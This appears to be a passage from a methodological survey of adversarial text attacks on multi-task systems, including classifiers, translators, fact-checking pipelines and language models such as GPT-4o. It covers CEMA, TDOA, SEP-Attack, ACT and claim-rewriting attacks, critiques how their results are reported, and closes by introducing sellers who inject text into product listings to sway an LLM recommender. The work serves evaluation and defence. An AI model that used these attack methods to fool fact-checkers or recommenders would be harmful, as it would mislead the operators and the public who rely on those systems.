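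An average also doesn't show how the failures are spread across texts. LI-ASR is 50% if every text loses half its labels, and also if half the texts lose all their labels and the rest lose none. A joint success rate counts each text as either a success or a failure, so a tester has to choose a rule for success, such as "all the original labels are gone", and can report LI-ASR beside it. The share of texts that meet this rule can't be higher than LI-ASR.

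### Counting queries

CEMA uses 100 queries for the 2,210 texts in SST5, or 0.045 per text. That figure is correct, but it depends on what one counts. The table shows the alternatives for a system with three components that an attacker may have to call separately.

| What the count includes | Total | Per text |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for training | 100 | 0.045 |
| Inputs for training and finished texts | 2,310 | 1.045 |
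| Component calls for training | 300 | 0.136 |
| Component calls for training and finished texts | 6,930 | 3.136 |

TDOA's tables use the opposite convention to CEMA's. They count the one query per text needed to send the finished version and leave out the 50 training queries. On 2,210 texts, counting both kinds of query gives 1.02 per text for TDOA and 1.045 for CEMA. The published figures of 1 and 0.045 make TDOA appear to use more than 20 times as many queries as CEMA, when the two use almost the same number.

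Attacks that search each text separately usually include success checks in their query counts. TransFool, for example, counts every call that checks whether BLEU has fallen far enough. CEMA makes no such checks. For a fair comparison, both counts should include one call for each finished text.

The number of texts also affects which attack needs fewer queries. In CEMA's comparison, HQA-Attack made 64,864 queries to the DistilBERT sentiment classifier on SST5, or about 29 per text. A customer with a single complaint would need 101 queries with CEMA and about 29 with HQA-Attack. At these rates, CEMA needs fewer queries in total once there are four or more texts.

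To find out whether an output has changed, a tester needs the system's output for every original text, which means submitting 2,210 inputs for SST5. An attacker doesn't need these queries, so a report should list them separately from those used in the attack.

### One text or the best of five

Extra attempts can raise a success rate considerably. Wang, Liang and colleagues found that TDOA's success rate against GPT-4.1 on SST5 was 50.8% with one version of each text and 80.7% with five. If the five attempts were independent and equally good, the rate would be about 97%, so the attack seems to fail on some texts whichever version is used.

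Both figures are useful, but they apply to different attackers. Someone who wants one fake review to get through can post five and ignore the failures, while a customer who submits a complaint form once has only one attempt. The shop is also more likely to notice five nearly identical reviews than a single fake one.

Extra attempts also make random changes look like successful attacks. If a language model changes its answer 5% of the time when it receives the same text again, resending each text five times will produce at least one changed answer for 22.6% of texts. The test on unaltered texts should therefore use the same number of attempts as the attack.

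Taking the best result for each task separately is a serious mistake in a combined system. Suppose an attacker sends three versions of one review.

| Version | Sentiment | Emotion | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 2 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | correct | wrong |

Every task fails on at least one of the three versions, so the best-of-three success rate for each task is 100%. The joint success rate is zero, because every version leaves one task correct. A tester should first check, for each version, whether all the tasks fail on it, and then check whether this is true of any version.

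### Whether the text still means the same

An attack also fails if its edit changes the right answer. Morris and colleagues divide the conditions for a valid adversarial text into four groups. The text should keep the original's meaning, stay grammatical, overlap enough with the original, and look unmodified to a reader. Not every attack needs all four. Misspellings violate the grammar condition, for instance, but a reader may still understand the text easily.

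They then tested two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. They asked people whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker also found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

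In one example, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. The new label seems fair for a baffling and sappy film, so this text reveals little about the classifier's weaknesses.

Morris and colleagues next ran TextFooler's search with a grammar check at every step and stricter similarity thresholds, which they chose by comparing similarity scores with human ratings. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often than TextFooler's. Earlier papers had suggested the reverse because TextFooler's constraints were looser.

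*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reached a similar conclusion by combining automatic measures with human judgements. Most of the attacks it tested fooled the classifiers, but the altered texts were often unnatural and often no longer matched their original labels.

These results are a reason for caution about cosine thresholds. No similarity score can guarantee that a text keeps its true label, although Wang, Xiao and colleagues write that CEMA's threshold ensures this. Changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a fifty-word review would probably leave the score high, but it reverses what the review says about safety. TDOA's threshold of 0.94 is also not necessarily stricter than CEMA's 0.8, because the two attacks use different encoders to turn texts into vectors.

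A tester can give a similarity threshold some meaning with the method of Morris and colleagues. Readers rate pairs of texts across a range of similarity scores, and the tester finds the score above which they generally agree that the meaning is the same. It also helps to report similarity from a different encoder than the one that filtered the candidates. Kalikman and colleagues took this precaution when measuring translation difficulty, and didn't judge the results of their search with the model that had guided it.

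Automatic measures of fluency can mislead too. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Kalikman and colleagues found that ATO-TwoPhase's texts had an average perplexity of 68.5, almost the same as the originals' 69.3. But human ratings fell from 4.0 to 2.4 for grammar and from 4.4 to 2.8 for how plausible the text would be online. The search had minimised perplexity directly, so a low score was no longer evidence of natural writing.

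These ratings are more recent than those of Morris and colleagues, but they don't show whether newer attacks preserve meaning, because ATO isn't designed to. The evaluations of CEMA and TDOA list only automatic measures. Their average similarities, mostly between 0.92 and 0.98, can't replace human ratings of whether the meaning is preserved.

Readers should judge character edits separately from word edits, because CEMA's overall success rate could come largely from typos that a spellchecker would remove. One misspelling in an online review would hardly surprise anyone, but five in a sentence might, and even one would stand out in a legal contract.

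A combined system also needs a check for each task, because one edit can preserve the right answer for some tasks and change it for others. If an attacker changes "I am furious about this kettle" to "I am upset about this kettle", the sentiment is still negative. But the right emotion label may have changed from "anger" to "sadness", and a French translation that uses a milder word is correct. Asking readers only whether the two sentences are similar would miss these changes. Readers should label the altered text without seeing the original or the system's answers, and a bilingual reader should judge the French against the altered English.

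The final success rate should exclude texts that fail these checks. If the joint rate is 46% and readers accept 60% of the successful texts as valid, the valid joint rate is 27.6%. Readers can check a random sample, but it should come from the successful texts, because an attack may succeed most often where it has changed the meaning.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a combined system should give:

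- the number of texts, and how many of them every task handled correctly before the attack;
- the rule for failure in each task, including the source of any reference translations;
- the ASR for each task and the joint success rate on the same texts, with margins of error;
- translation scores before and after the attack, and the same scores for harmless paraphrases;
- how often outputs change when the tester sends unaltered texts again;
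- the number of versions sent per text, and the joint rate for the first version alone;
- queries for training, searching, checking and sending, with the number of component calls per input;
- the encoder and similarity threshold, and separate results for character and word edits;
- human judgements of meaning and of the right answer for each task, and the joint rate after removing invalid texts.

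## Reported results on classifiers, translation services and language models

CEMA's published experiments cover victim models ranging from small, publicly downloadable classifiers to commercial translators and GPT-4o. The results are separate success rates for each task, not joint rates across tasks.

### Two classifiers and a translator

Wang, Xiao and colleagues built two of their victim systems from public models. The DistilBERT system has a sentiment classifier, an emotion classifier and OPUS-MT, which translates English into Chinese. The RoBERTa system has the same two kinds of classifier and T5-small, which translates into French. CEMA attacked both systems with the film reviews in SST5 and the Twitter messages in Emotion, using 100 auxiliary texts each time.

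The comparison included eight attacks designed for classifiers and six designed for translators, each run against one model at a time. The table shows the results on SST5, with the strongest competing attack for each model. Hot-trans edits characters, and RA uses reinforcement learning to choose its edits.

| Victim model | Measure | CEMA | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | ASR | 73.57% | 46.11% (HQA-Attack) |
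| DistilBERT, emotion | ASR | 62.27% | 41.90% (PSO) |
| OPUS-MT, Chinese | BLEU | 0.14 | 0.24 (Hot-trans) |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | ASR | 75.66% | 41.50% (PSO) |
| RoBERTa, emotion | ASR | 64.01% | 40.95% (TextBugger) |
| T5-small, French | BLEU | 0.18 | 0.19 (RA) |

CEMA outperformed the competing methods on the classifiers by 20 to 34 percentage points, a gap far too large to be chance with 2,210 texts. Its task was also harder, because the same altered review had to work on all three models, while the competing methods could produce a different text for each. Its texts were closer to the originals than those of the best translation attacks, with an average similarity of about 0.93, compared with 0.85 for Hot-trans and 0.87 for RA.

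On the Twitter messages, CEMA's success rates were 80.80% and 65.40% against the two DistilBERT classifiers, and 60.40% and 59.60% against the two RoBERTa classifiers. Its smallest lead over the next-best attack was about 15 points. In translation, CEMA lowered OPUS-MT's BLEU score to 0.15, compared with 0.20 for Hot-trans. It lowered T5-small's score to 0.23, but three competing attacks lowered it further. Wang, Xiao and colleagues write in their introduction that CEMA improves on the second-best translation attack by at least 0.05 BLEU, which is true for OPUS-MT but not for T5-small.

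After TransFool's attacks, OPUS-MT still scored 0.77 on SST5 and 0.81 on Emotion. Translation systems seldom score that high against a human translation, so the reference was probably OPUS-MT's own translation of the original text.

### Which classifier, and which labels?

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which classifiers produced the Twitter results. The main table lists 80.80% and 60.40%, as well as 65.40% and 59.60%, under the emotion classifiers, and has no Twitter results for the sentiment classifiers. The appendix lists 80.80% and 60.40% under the sentiment classifiers.

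The competing attacks' query counts suggest that the appendix swaps the sentiment and emotion classifier labels for the Twitter messages. On SST5, BAE made about 47,000 queries to each sentiment classifier and 60,000 to 62,000 to each emotion classifier. On the Twitter messages, it made 56,000 to 60,000 queries in the columns where CEMA scored 80.80% and 60.40%, and about 48,000 in the other two. PSO and LeapAttack follow the same pattern. The classifier labels in the appendix's ablation results for Twitter messages are probably swapped too, although this doesn't affect any averages.

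SST5 has sentiment labels but no emotion labels, so when CEMA changes an emotion classifier's prediction for a film review, nobody knows whether the original prediction was right. A review that says "The plot is thin" doesn't clearly express any of the Emotion dataset's six categories (sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise). A classifier that has to choose one may have low confidence in its choice, and a small edit could easily change it. The same problem affects the sentiment classifiers on Twitter messages, which have only emotion labels.

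The RoBERTa emotion classifier can give a text one or more of 28 labels, according to Hugging Face's *roberta base go emotions*, so its outputs do not match the six categories in the Emotion dataset. Whether an attack counts as successful therefore depends on how the experimenter reduces several labels to one answer. For example, if the model returns "admiration" and "joy" for the original text and only "joy" for the altered text, the attack could count as a success or a failure.

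### How strong were the competing attacks?

CEMA's competitors were limited to 55 queries per text. The reported query totals are consistent with that limit, since the highest works out to about 48 per text. Many attacks used far fewer. For example, against the DistilBERT sentiment classifier on SST5, LeapAttack averaged about ten queries per review and PSO about eleven.

A limit of 55 queries is reasonable for an attacker who pays for every call, but it handicaps methods designed to use more. HQA-Attack was allowed 1,000 queries per text in the main tests of its own paper. The next table compares the success rates of three attacks on short film reviews in three studies. The CEMA and TDOA comparisons used DistilBERT with five sentiment classes, while *SEP-Attack* used BERT with two classes and up to 100 queries per text.

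| Attack | In CEMA's comparison | In TDOA's comparison | In SEP-Attack's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 30.4% | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 46.1% | 37.5% | 61.4% |
| LeapAttack | 32.6% | 41.4% | 63.1% |

All three attacks did worse in CEMA's comparison than in SEP-Attack's. CEMA's comparison used five classes, which should have made labels easier to change, because moving a text to a neighbouring class counts as a success. Its smaller query budget may explain some of the difference.

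TextBugger's rise from 30.4% to 79.1% is the most serious discrepancy. The victims may be different models. Wang, Xiao and colleagues identify the exact DistilBERT model they attacked, whereas Wang, Liang and colleagues link to their other victims but not to their DistilBERT model. The query limits also differed, since one attack in the TDOA comparison averaged 68 queries per text. TextBugger also made heavier edits in that comparison, with an average similarity of 0.952 instead of 0.978. A weaker victim or a higher query limit would normally help HQA-Attack too, but its success rate fell.

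If both studies attacked the same classifier, TextBugger's 79.1% is higher than CEMA's 73.57%. TextBugger needs more information from the victim and used 40 queries per text, so CEMA would still be useful to an attacker with less access. However, CEMA's large lead in the main table would then depend on the experiment's limits on competing methods.

CEMA's ablation gives another reason to suspect that TextBugger was restricted in the comparison. When CEMA used only TextBugger to attack its substitute, the resulting texts fooled the DistilBERT sentiment classifier 50.4% of the time. When TextBugger attacked that classifier directly, it succeeded only 30.4% of the time. An attack on a substitute should normally do worse than the same attack on the victim. CEMA's looser similarity threshold of 0.8 may have allowed its version of TextBugger to make larger edits. However, the advantage disappears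 on the DistilBERT emotion classifier, where the substitute attack scored 29.2% and the direct attack 30.0%.

Some figures for competing methods look like copying errors. TextBugger has the same success rate (20.85%), similarity (0.978) and total queries (67,007) against the RoBERTa sentiment classifier on SST5 and a DistilBERT classifier on Emotion, although these datasets contain different numbers of texts. In TDOA's results for GPT-4.1, HQA-Attack and LeapAttack each have the same figures on both datasets.

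Wang, Xiao and colleagues score each competitor only on the model it was attacking, which leaves out the most informative comparison for a combined system. They could also have tested HQA-Attack's altered reviews, which targeted the sentiment classifier, on the emotion classifier and the translator. Those reviews would probably have fooled the emotion classifier some of the time and lowered BLEU nearly every time, since almost any edit changes a translation. CEMA needs to beat the joint success rate of such reviews, which a tester can measure with little extra work because the texts already exist.

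### Commercial services

Researchers have tried to fool commercial text services since at least 2019, when Li, Ji and colleagues presented *TextBugger* as an attack on real-world applications. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) trained local models to imitate commercial translators, then attacked the imitations. Some of the resulting texts also made the real services fail. This method needs far more data than CEMA, because the attacker has to train a working translator.

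*SEP-Attack* reports more recent tests of commercial sentiment services, comparing seven attacks on the same 100 Yelp reviews. The first four attacks in the table could make up to 100 queries per review, and the other three up to 10.

| Attack | Alibaba Cloud | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 56.5% | 17.5% |
| BBA | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| LeapAttack | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 55.4% | 37.1% |
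| Ensemble | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| HAWR | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| SEP-Attack | 64.1% | 75.3% |

The SEP-Attack evaluation includes only reviews that the service classified correctly before the attack. The reported percentages are consistent with totals of 92 such reviews for Alibaba and 97 for Google. If those totals are right, SEP-Attack succeeded against Alibaba's service on 59 reviews and LeapAttack on 55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Against Google's service, SEP-Attack succeeded on 73 reviews and HQA-Attack on 36, a clear lead for SEP-Attack.

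The results also show that one service's resistance to attack is a poor predictor of another's. Google's service withstood TextBugger much better than Alibaba's did, but was more vulnerable to SEP-Attack. A shop that uses a commercial sentiment classifier should therefore test that service with more than one attack.

CEMA's third victim system combined Baidu Translate, translating into French, with Ali Translate, translating into Chinese. On film reviews, CEMA reduced Baidu's BLEU score to 0.29 and Ali's to 0.15, while TransFool, the better of its two competitors, reduced them to 0.51 and 0.59. On Twitter messages, CEMA's score was much lower than TransFool's on Ali (0.29 compared with 0.49) but only slightly lower on Baidu (0.35 compared with 0.36). Each service was tested with only one target language, so it is unclear from these results whether Ali Translate is more fragile than Baidu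 or whether Chinese translations lose BLEU more easily.

TDOA's translation tests use both languages with every service, which separates these effects. Wang, Liang and colleagues treat every possible translation as a label in an infinite list, so they can cluster translations the way they cluster emotions. They used texts from Opus100, a collection of sentences paired with translations, and measured the relative decrease in BLEU (RDBLEU), where a higher figure means more damage.

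| Service and language | TDOA, one version | TDOA, five versions | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 (TransFool) |
| Ali, French | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.38 (PROTES) |
| Baidu, French | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.36 (PROTES) |
| Google, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 (TransFool) |
| Ali, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 (PROTES) |
| Baidu, Chinese | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 (PROTES) |

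Every service lost a larger share of its score in Chinese than in French, which suggests that the target language is at least part of the reason for CEMA's better result on Ali Translate. Google was the most resistant in both languages, and Ali and Baidu were nearly equal.

TDOA's lead over earlier attacks is modest. Its largest lead is 0.11 RDBLEU, against Ali Translate in French. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to 0.64, but that is TDOA's highest score. PROTES, a black-box attack on translators, did more damage to Baidu's Chinese translations and tied with TDOA on Ali's, but it made much larger edits. Its edited texts had an average similarity to the originals of about 0.7, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for TDOA, and it needed 35 to 57 queries per text.

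CEMA's results for the same services can't be compared with these, because they don't include BLEU scores from before the attack.

### Six tasks, summaries and pictures

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also combined all four classifiers and both public translators into one system with six tasks. CEMA's average success rate over the eight classifier results was 71.3%, slightly higher than the 67.7% for the three-task systems. Average BLEU rose from about 0.18 to 0.21, so the attack damaged the translations slightly less.

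Doubling the number of tasks did not make each one harder to attack. This is consistent with how CEMA works, since the attacker looks for a text that changes the cluster and doesn't have to satisfy a separate condition for each task. An extra task only alters the clusters slightly.

The classifier labels may be wrong here too. As printed, the success rates on film reviews were 7 and 13 points lower than for the three-task systems with the sentiment classifiers, and 14 and 11 points higher with the emotion classifiers. If the sentiment and emotion headings are swapped for this dataset, no rate differs by more than five points.

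Another experiment attacked captions for pictures of Pokémon. Each caption went to Google Translate, a summarisation model and Stable Diffusion V2, which generates pictures from text. After the attack, the translations scored 0.29 BLEU. The summaries lost 47% of their ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and the pictures lost 56% of their CLIP score, which estimates how well a picture matches a text.

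These results show that CEMA's procedure can run on a system with such varied outputs, but they are hard to interpret as success rates. The experiment doesn't compare CEMA with another attack or with random edits. An output that is faithful to the altered text can also lose points if the score compares it with the original. Suppose an attacker changes "a small green dragon" to "a small jade dragon" and the model draws a dragon carved from stone. The picture matches the altered caption but would score badly against the original. A viewer who saw both captions could tell whether the model had made a mistake. A one-sentence caption also gives a summariser little to shorten, so an operator who summarises long complaints should test those separately.

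### Language models

CEMA was less successful against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which had to translate and classify each text in a single prompt. Its success rate on the emotion task was between 32% and 39%, roughly half its rate against the smaller classifiers. Their translations also changed less than those of the public translators, with an average BLEU score of 0.43.

Deleting random characters changed the language models' emotion label for 14% to 18% of texts. This is a useful control because it counts label changes that occur without a planned attack. CEMA's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher. Random deletion may still be a weak baseline, since it can hit unimportant words as easily as important ones. A tester should also try random synonym replacements that are as similar to the original texts, on average, as CEMA's.

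Wang, Xiao and colleagues justify their small query budget partly by citing a limit of 50 ChatGPT messages per week. At that rate, an attacker could collect outputs for 100 auxiliary texts in two weeks but would need about 44 weeks to send altered versions of all 2,210 film reviews. An attacker who pays for API access would not face this limit.

Wang, Liang and colleagues tested TDOA on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, giving each model only one task at a time. The table compares TDOA with its three strongest competitors. CE Attack prompts the model to state its confidence and uses the answer in place of a probability, while Emoji Attack adds sequences of emoji. The query counts exclude TDOA's 50 training queries.

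| Attack | Queries per text | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST5 | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4.1, SST5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE Attack | 12 to 17 | 58.0% | 55.6% | 60.3% | 66.8% |
| Emoji Attack | 9 to 10 | 49.9% | 49.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| HQA-Attack | about 7 | 32.4% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 32.4% |
| TDOA, one version | 1 | 40.8% | 32.0% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five versions | 5 | 63.7% | 56.1% | 75.2% | 80.7% |

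With one version per text, TDOA had a lower success rate than CE Attack in all four tests and than Emoji Attack in both tests on GPT-4o. With five versions, it had the highest success rate in every test, though it led CE Attack by only half a percentage point for GPT-4o on SST5. Giving TDOA five attempts is fair because attacks that query the victim repeatedly can also discard versions that fail.

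Emoji Attack's results need separate treatment because the emoji it adds can express emotion, even though every word stays in place. If adding a laughing face to a message changes the model's answer from "sadness" to "joy", the new answer may be reasonable.

Wang, Liang and colleagues used TDOA to attack three multi-label classifiers, which can assign several emotions to one text. One version of TDOA removed, on average, between 29% and 53% of the original labels (a measure called LI-ASR). Its lead over the strongest competitor ranged from 1 to 14 points. The smallest lead was on RoBERTa with film reviews, where TDOA scored 29.3% and BAE 28.4%. On single-label classifiers trained on SST5, one version of TDOA did worse than TextBugger, BAE and DeepWordBug, while five versions did better than all three.

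The paper appears unfinished. Its introduction gives a maximum success rate of "XX", and the experimental setup names Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3 as additional victim models, but neither appears in the results tables. Small differences between attacks in its results therefore warrant caution.

*SEP-Attack*, from a different research group, fooled GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 64% to 73% of Yelp reviews, but on only 32% to 42% of news articles. These rates count the best of up to ten versions of each text. The gap could be due to the reviews' greater length, which gives an attacker more words to change, or to the difference between classifying sentiment and sorting news by subject.

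Newer models have since superseded all of these language models, and the published success rates may not apply to them. A newer model is not necessarily more resistant. One version of TDOA fooled GPT-4.1 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 9.5 points on Twitter messages and 18.8 on film reviews. CE Attack also did better on GPT-4.1, while Emoji Attack did slightly worse. An operator who replaces a language model should test the new one against several attacks.

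None of these three studies repeats another's experiments. TDOA shares two authors with CEMA but doesn't use it as a baseline, and *SEP-Attack* tests one classification task at a time. An independent team could start with CEMA's DistilBERT system, since all three of its models are public, and record every output for each altered text. This would show which classifier each success rate belongs to and provide the missing joint rate.

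## Systems whose components run in sequence

When the shop translates Spanish reviews into English before classifying them, the translator can remove an attacker's edit, pass it on or enlarge it.

Suppose a customer writes "El hervidor es excelente" (the kettle is excellent), and the classifier labels the English translation positive. If an attacker misspells the last word as "excelnte", the translator may still produce "The kettle is excellent", so the misspelling never reaches the classifier. If the attacker writes "estupendo" instead, the translator may produce "The kettle is terrific", which is faithful but might still fool the classifier. If the attacker writes "es una pasada", a colloquial way to say something is amazing, the translator may produce "The kettle is a pass". The classifier may then label it neutral, which is fair for that English sentence but wrong for the review.

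### One failed stage can be enough

The table gives invented figures for a batch of altered Spanish reviews.

| What the translator does with the edit | Share of reviews | Wrong label, within this group | Wrong label, share of all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes it on faithfully | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Enlarges it into a mistranslation | 20% | 70% | 14% |

The final label is wrong for 26% of the reviews. In 12% the classifier misjudged a correct translation, and in 14% it received a bad one. The shop acts on the final label, so the tester should count all 26%. The joint success rate used for parallel systems would count only the 14% in which both the translation and the label are wrong.

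A better translator may help less than expected, because a faithfully translated edit can still fool the classifier. If the shop buys one that faithfully translates half of the edits the current one mistranslates, the failure rate falls only to 23% (40% × 40% + 10% × 70%).

A tester with access to the whole system can find out which stage failed by giving the classifier a correct human translation of the altered review. If the classifier then labels it correctly, the translator caused the failure. An attacker who sees only the label cannot run this test.

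### How many edits a translator removes

In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen (2023) ran six attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews, then translated the adversarial texts into Spanish, German or French and back into English. On average, over 66% of the texts stopped fooling the classifier after at least one of the three round trips.

A system with only one translator would remove fewer adversarial texts. About 51% of the texts from TextFooler, the attack that translation weakened most, seem to have survived a round trip through any single language. The shop's reviews are also translated once instead of twice, which probably leaves more of the attacker's edits in place.

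Attackers who expect a system to translate its input can account for this when they search for adversarial texts. Bhandari and Chen translated each candidate into another language and back during the search, and kept only those that still fooled the classifier. The modified attacks succeeded on 60% to 75% as many texts as the original attacks. Texts chosen because they still fooled the classifier after round trips through two of the three languages also fooled it after a round trip through the third 67% to 74% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which translation the system uses.

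However, these texts needed heavier editing. TextFooler changed 56% of the words in Yelp reviews, up from 41%, and a review with more than half its words replaced may no longer mean the same thing.

### Attacks aimed at the label after translation

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) comes closest to attacking a system in which a translator passes its output to a classifier. Its attack, ACT (Altering Class of Translation), changes an English sentence so that a classifier puts the French translation in a different class. The attacker doesn't need either model's weights, but does see the translation and the classifier's logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts to probabilities.

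ACT adapts two word-replacement attacks, TextFooler and BAE. The attacker still ranks words by deleting them, but now measures the fall in this score:

S = w + 3 × sim(y, y′)

Here w is the classifier's logit for the correct label, and sim(y, y′) is the BLEU score between the original translation and the new one. A word therefore ranks high if it affects the label, the translation or both. The search stops when BLEU is below 0.4 and a wrong label's logit exceeds the correct label's by more than 2.

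On SST-2, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, ACT changed the class of 40.23% of the translations with TextFooler and 38.08% with BAE. Three attacks that aimed only to damage the translation changed the class of 2% to 10%. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured success with a second classifier not used in the search, so these rates don't simply reflect quirks of the classifier that guided the search.

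A classifier often assigns a badly damaged translation the same class as the original translation. TransFool's edits to the input of another English–French translator, mBART50, lowered the BLEU score between the old and new translations to 0.44 on average, but only 9.5% of the translations changed class. Low BLEU scores in tests of parallel systems are therefore poor evidence that a classifier would fail on those translations.

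ACT did worse on news articles with four possible topics, changing the class of 22.84% of them with TextFooler and 7.58% with BAE. An article may mention a football match or a bank throughout, so the attacker has more to disguise than in a one-sentence film review.

The attack is meant to fool the translator, not the classifier, but the human evaluation leaves some doubt about which one failed. French speakers judged the sentiment of 80 translations from successful attacks. The paper reports that their judgements agreed with the dataset's labels 71.3% of the time, and presents this as evidence that most translations had changed sentiment. But those labels describe the original reviews, so agreement with them would mean that most translations had kept their sentiment and the classifier was wrong. The sentence may contain a slip, since the paper then says that most readers' labels matched the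 classifier's. A tester who needs to know which stage to fix would have to repeat the evaluation.

Some of the edits may also have changed the meaning of the English sentences. In one example, "a solidly entertaining little film" became "a solidly goofy little film", and the French translation used a word meaning "nasty". An English classifier gave 72% of the altered sentences the same class as the originals. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the English sentence's class to stay the same, ACT's success rate with TextFooler fell from 40.23% to 33.92%.

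Another attack treated the translator and classifier as one system and counted a mistake by either model as a success. It succeeded much more often and changed the translations less. The attacker's task was easier because either model could fail and, presumably, because the text no longer had to fool a separate classifier.

### Rewriting claims for fact-checking pipelines

ACT's attacker still sees scores and the intermediate translation. Bethany and colleagues tested four fact-checking pipelines, which compare claims with retrieved evidence. Their attacker saw only the final verdict, true or false, and could make at most ten queries per claim.

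The 500 test claims came from LIAR-New, a dataset of political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Of the four systems, Verifact and ICL are research systems that use Google Search and a language model. Perplexity is a commercial service that searches the web, and ClaimBuster is an older system that finds evidence by matching words.

In the attack, a language model rewrites the whole claim instead of replacing single words. Automatic checks test whether the rewrite keeps the meaning and reads well, and the pipeline returns a verdict on it. If the rewrite fails any check or the verdict is still correct, a second language model uses the results to revise the instructions for the next attempt. The attack stops when a rewrite passes every check and gets the wrong verdict, or after ten attempts.

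The table compares this attack with a version that never revises its instructions and with the best of four word- and character-level attacks.

| Pipeline | Accuracy before the attack | Best word- or character-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
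| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

Rewriting and retrying account for most of the attack's success, since the version with fixed instructions already reaches most of the final success rate. Revising the instructions helped most against ICL, adding about ten points. The full attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim and reached 60% to 75% of its final success rate within four attempts.

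The paper's confidence intervals are based on 500 claims for every rate, but most of the rates match a smaller denominator, the number of claims that each pipeline initially judged correctly. For example, Perplexity was right on 431 claims, and 86 of 431 is 19.95%. With the smaller denominators, ICL's margin of error grows from 4.0 to about 4.8 points, which doesn't change the overall findings.

About 85% of the claims in the dataset count as false, so a program that always answered "false" would be more accurate than Verifact or ICL, and no rewrite could change its verdict. Such a program would be useless, so a tester should report a system's results for true and false claims separately.

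### How much the fact-checking results prove

The 97.02% success rate against ClaimBuster mostly reflects its fragile word matching. Bethany and colleagues counted it as an error when ClaimBuster answered that it did not have enough information, which may happen simply because a reworded claim matches nothing in the database. For a newsroom, an unanswered claim that goes to a human is much less harmful than a false claim marked true, but both count equally toward the success rate.

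The comparison with word- and character-level attacks is also uneven. Those attacks need probabilities, which the pipelines don't return, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a local RoBERTa classifier trained on similar political claims and then tested the altered claims on the pipelines. That classifier doesn't use evidence, so the features that lead it to label a claim false may have little effect on a pipeline's verdict. The attacks were also limited to ten queries per claim, though TextFooler used hundreds per text in earlier tests on single classifiers.

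Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, but argue that the version with fixed instructions shows that rewriting helps more than direct access to the pipeline. This doesn't follow, because that version also queried the pipeline directly and could discard failed rewrites. A fairer test would use ordinary synonym replacement to make up to ten versions of each claim, send them to the pipeline, and stop at the first wrong verdict.

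Another missing control is sending each unchanged claim ten times. If a pipeline gave a wrong verdict on a random 1% of queries, ten queries would produce at least one wrong verdict for 9.6% of claims, nearly half of Perplexity's 19.95%. The real rate of random errors is unknown and could be much lower.

It is unclear whether the rewrites keep the meaning of the original claims. Bethany and colleagues set the similarity thresholds using human ratings of 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, but those pairs did not come from the attack's successful rewrites. The raters' agreement about meaning was only moderate to good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and also performed one of the meaning checks.

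This matters because the successful rewrites often added words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Suppose a city closed two libraries and someone falsely claims that it closed ten. The rewrite "The city reportedly closed as many as ten libraries" could be true if a newspaper had already reported the wrong number, so a pipeline that accepts it may be right. Since most of the claims were false, hedging would tend to bring them closer to the truth, which would inflate the success rate. Human readers would need to fact-check the rewrites to find out by how much.

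Besides hedging, the rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the original claims, harder to read and different in sentence structure. Bethany and colleagues suggest that hedging, length and new structure disrupt the search for evidence, and that complexity disrupts the comparison between claim and evidence, but they note that these links are correlational. Their analysis also compares successful rewrites with the original claims, not with failed rewrites, so the same features might appear just as often in the failures and could simply be how GPT-4o writes. A tester who can see the evidence a pipeline retrieves could check directly whether it changed after the rewrite.

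The paper also associates resistance to attack with a pipeline's design and accuracy, but four pipelines are too few to separate these factors. Verifact was easier to fool than ICL, even though it is more accurate.

### What happens to an edit before the last stage

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from product search, that edits can disappear or grow as they pass through a system. The system recommends products in three stages. A search engine retrieves ten products, a language model reorders them and keeps five, and the same model then recommends three. The attacker is a seller who adds text to one product's listing to get it recommended.

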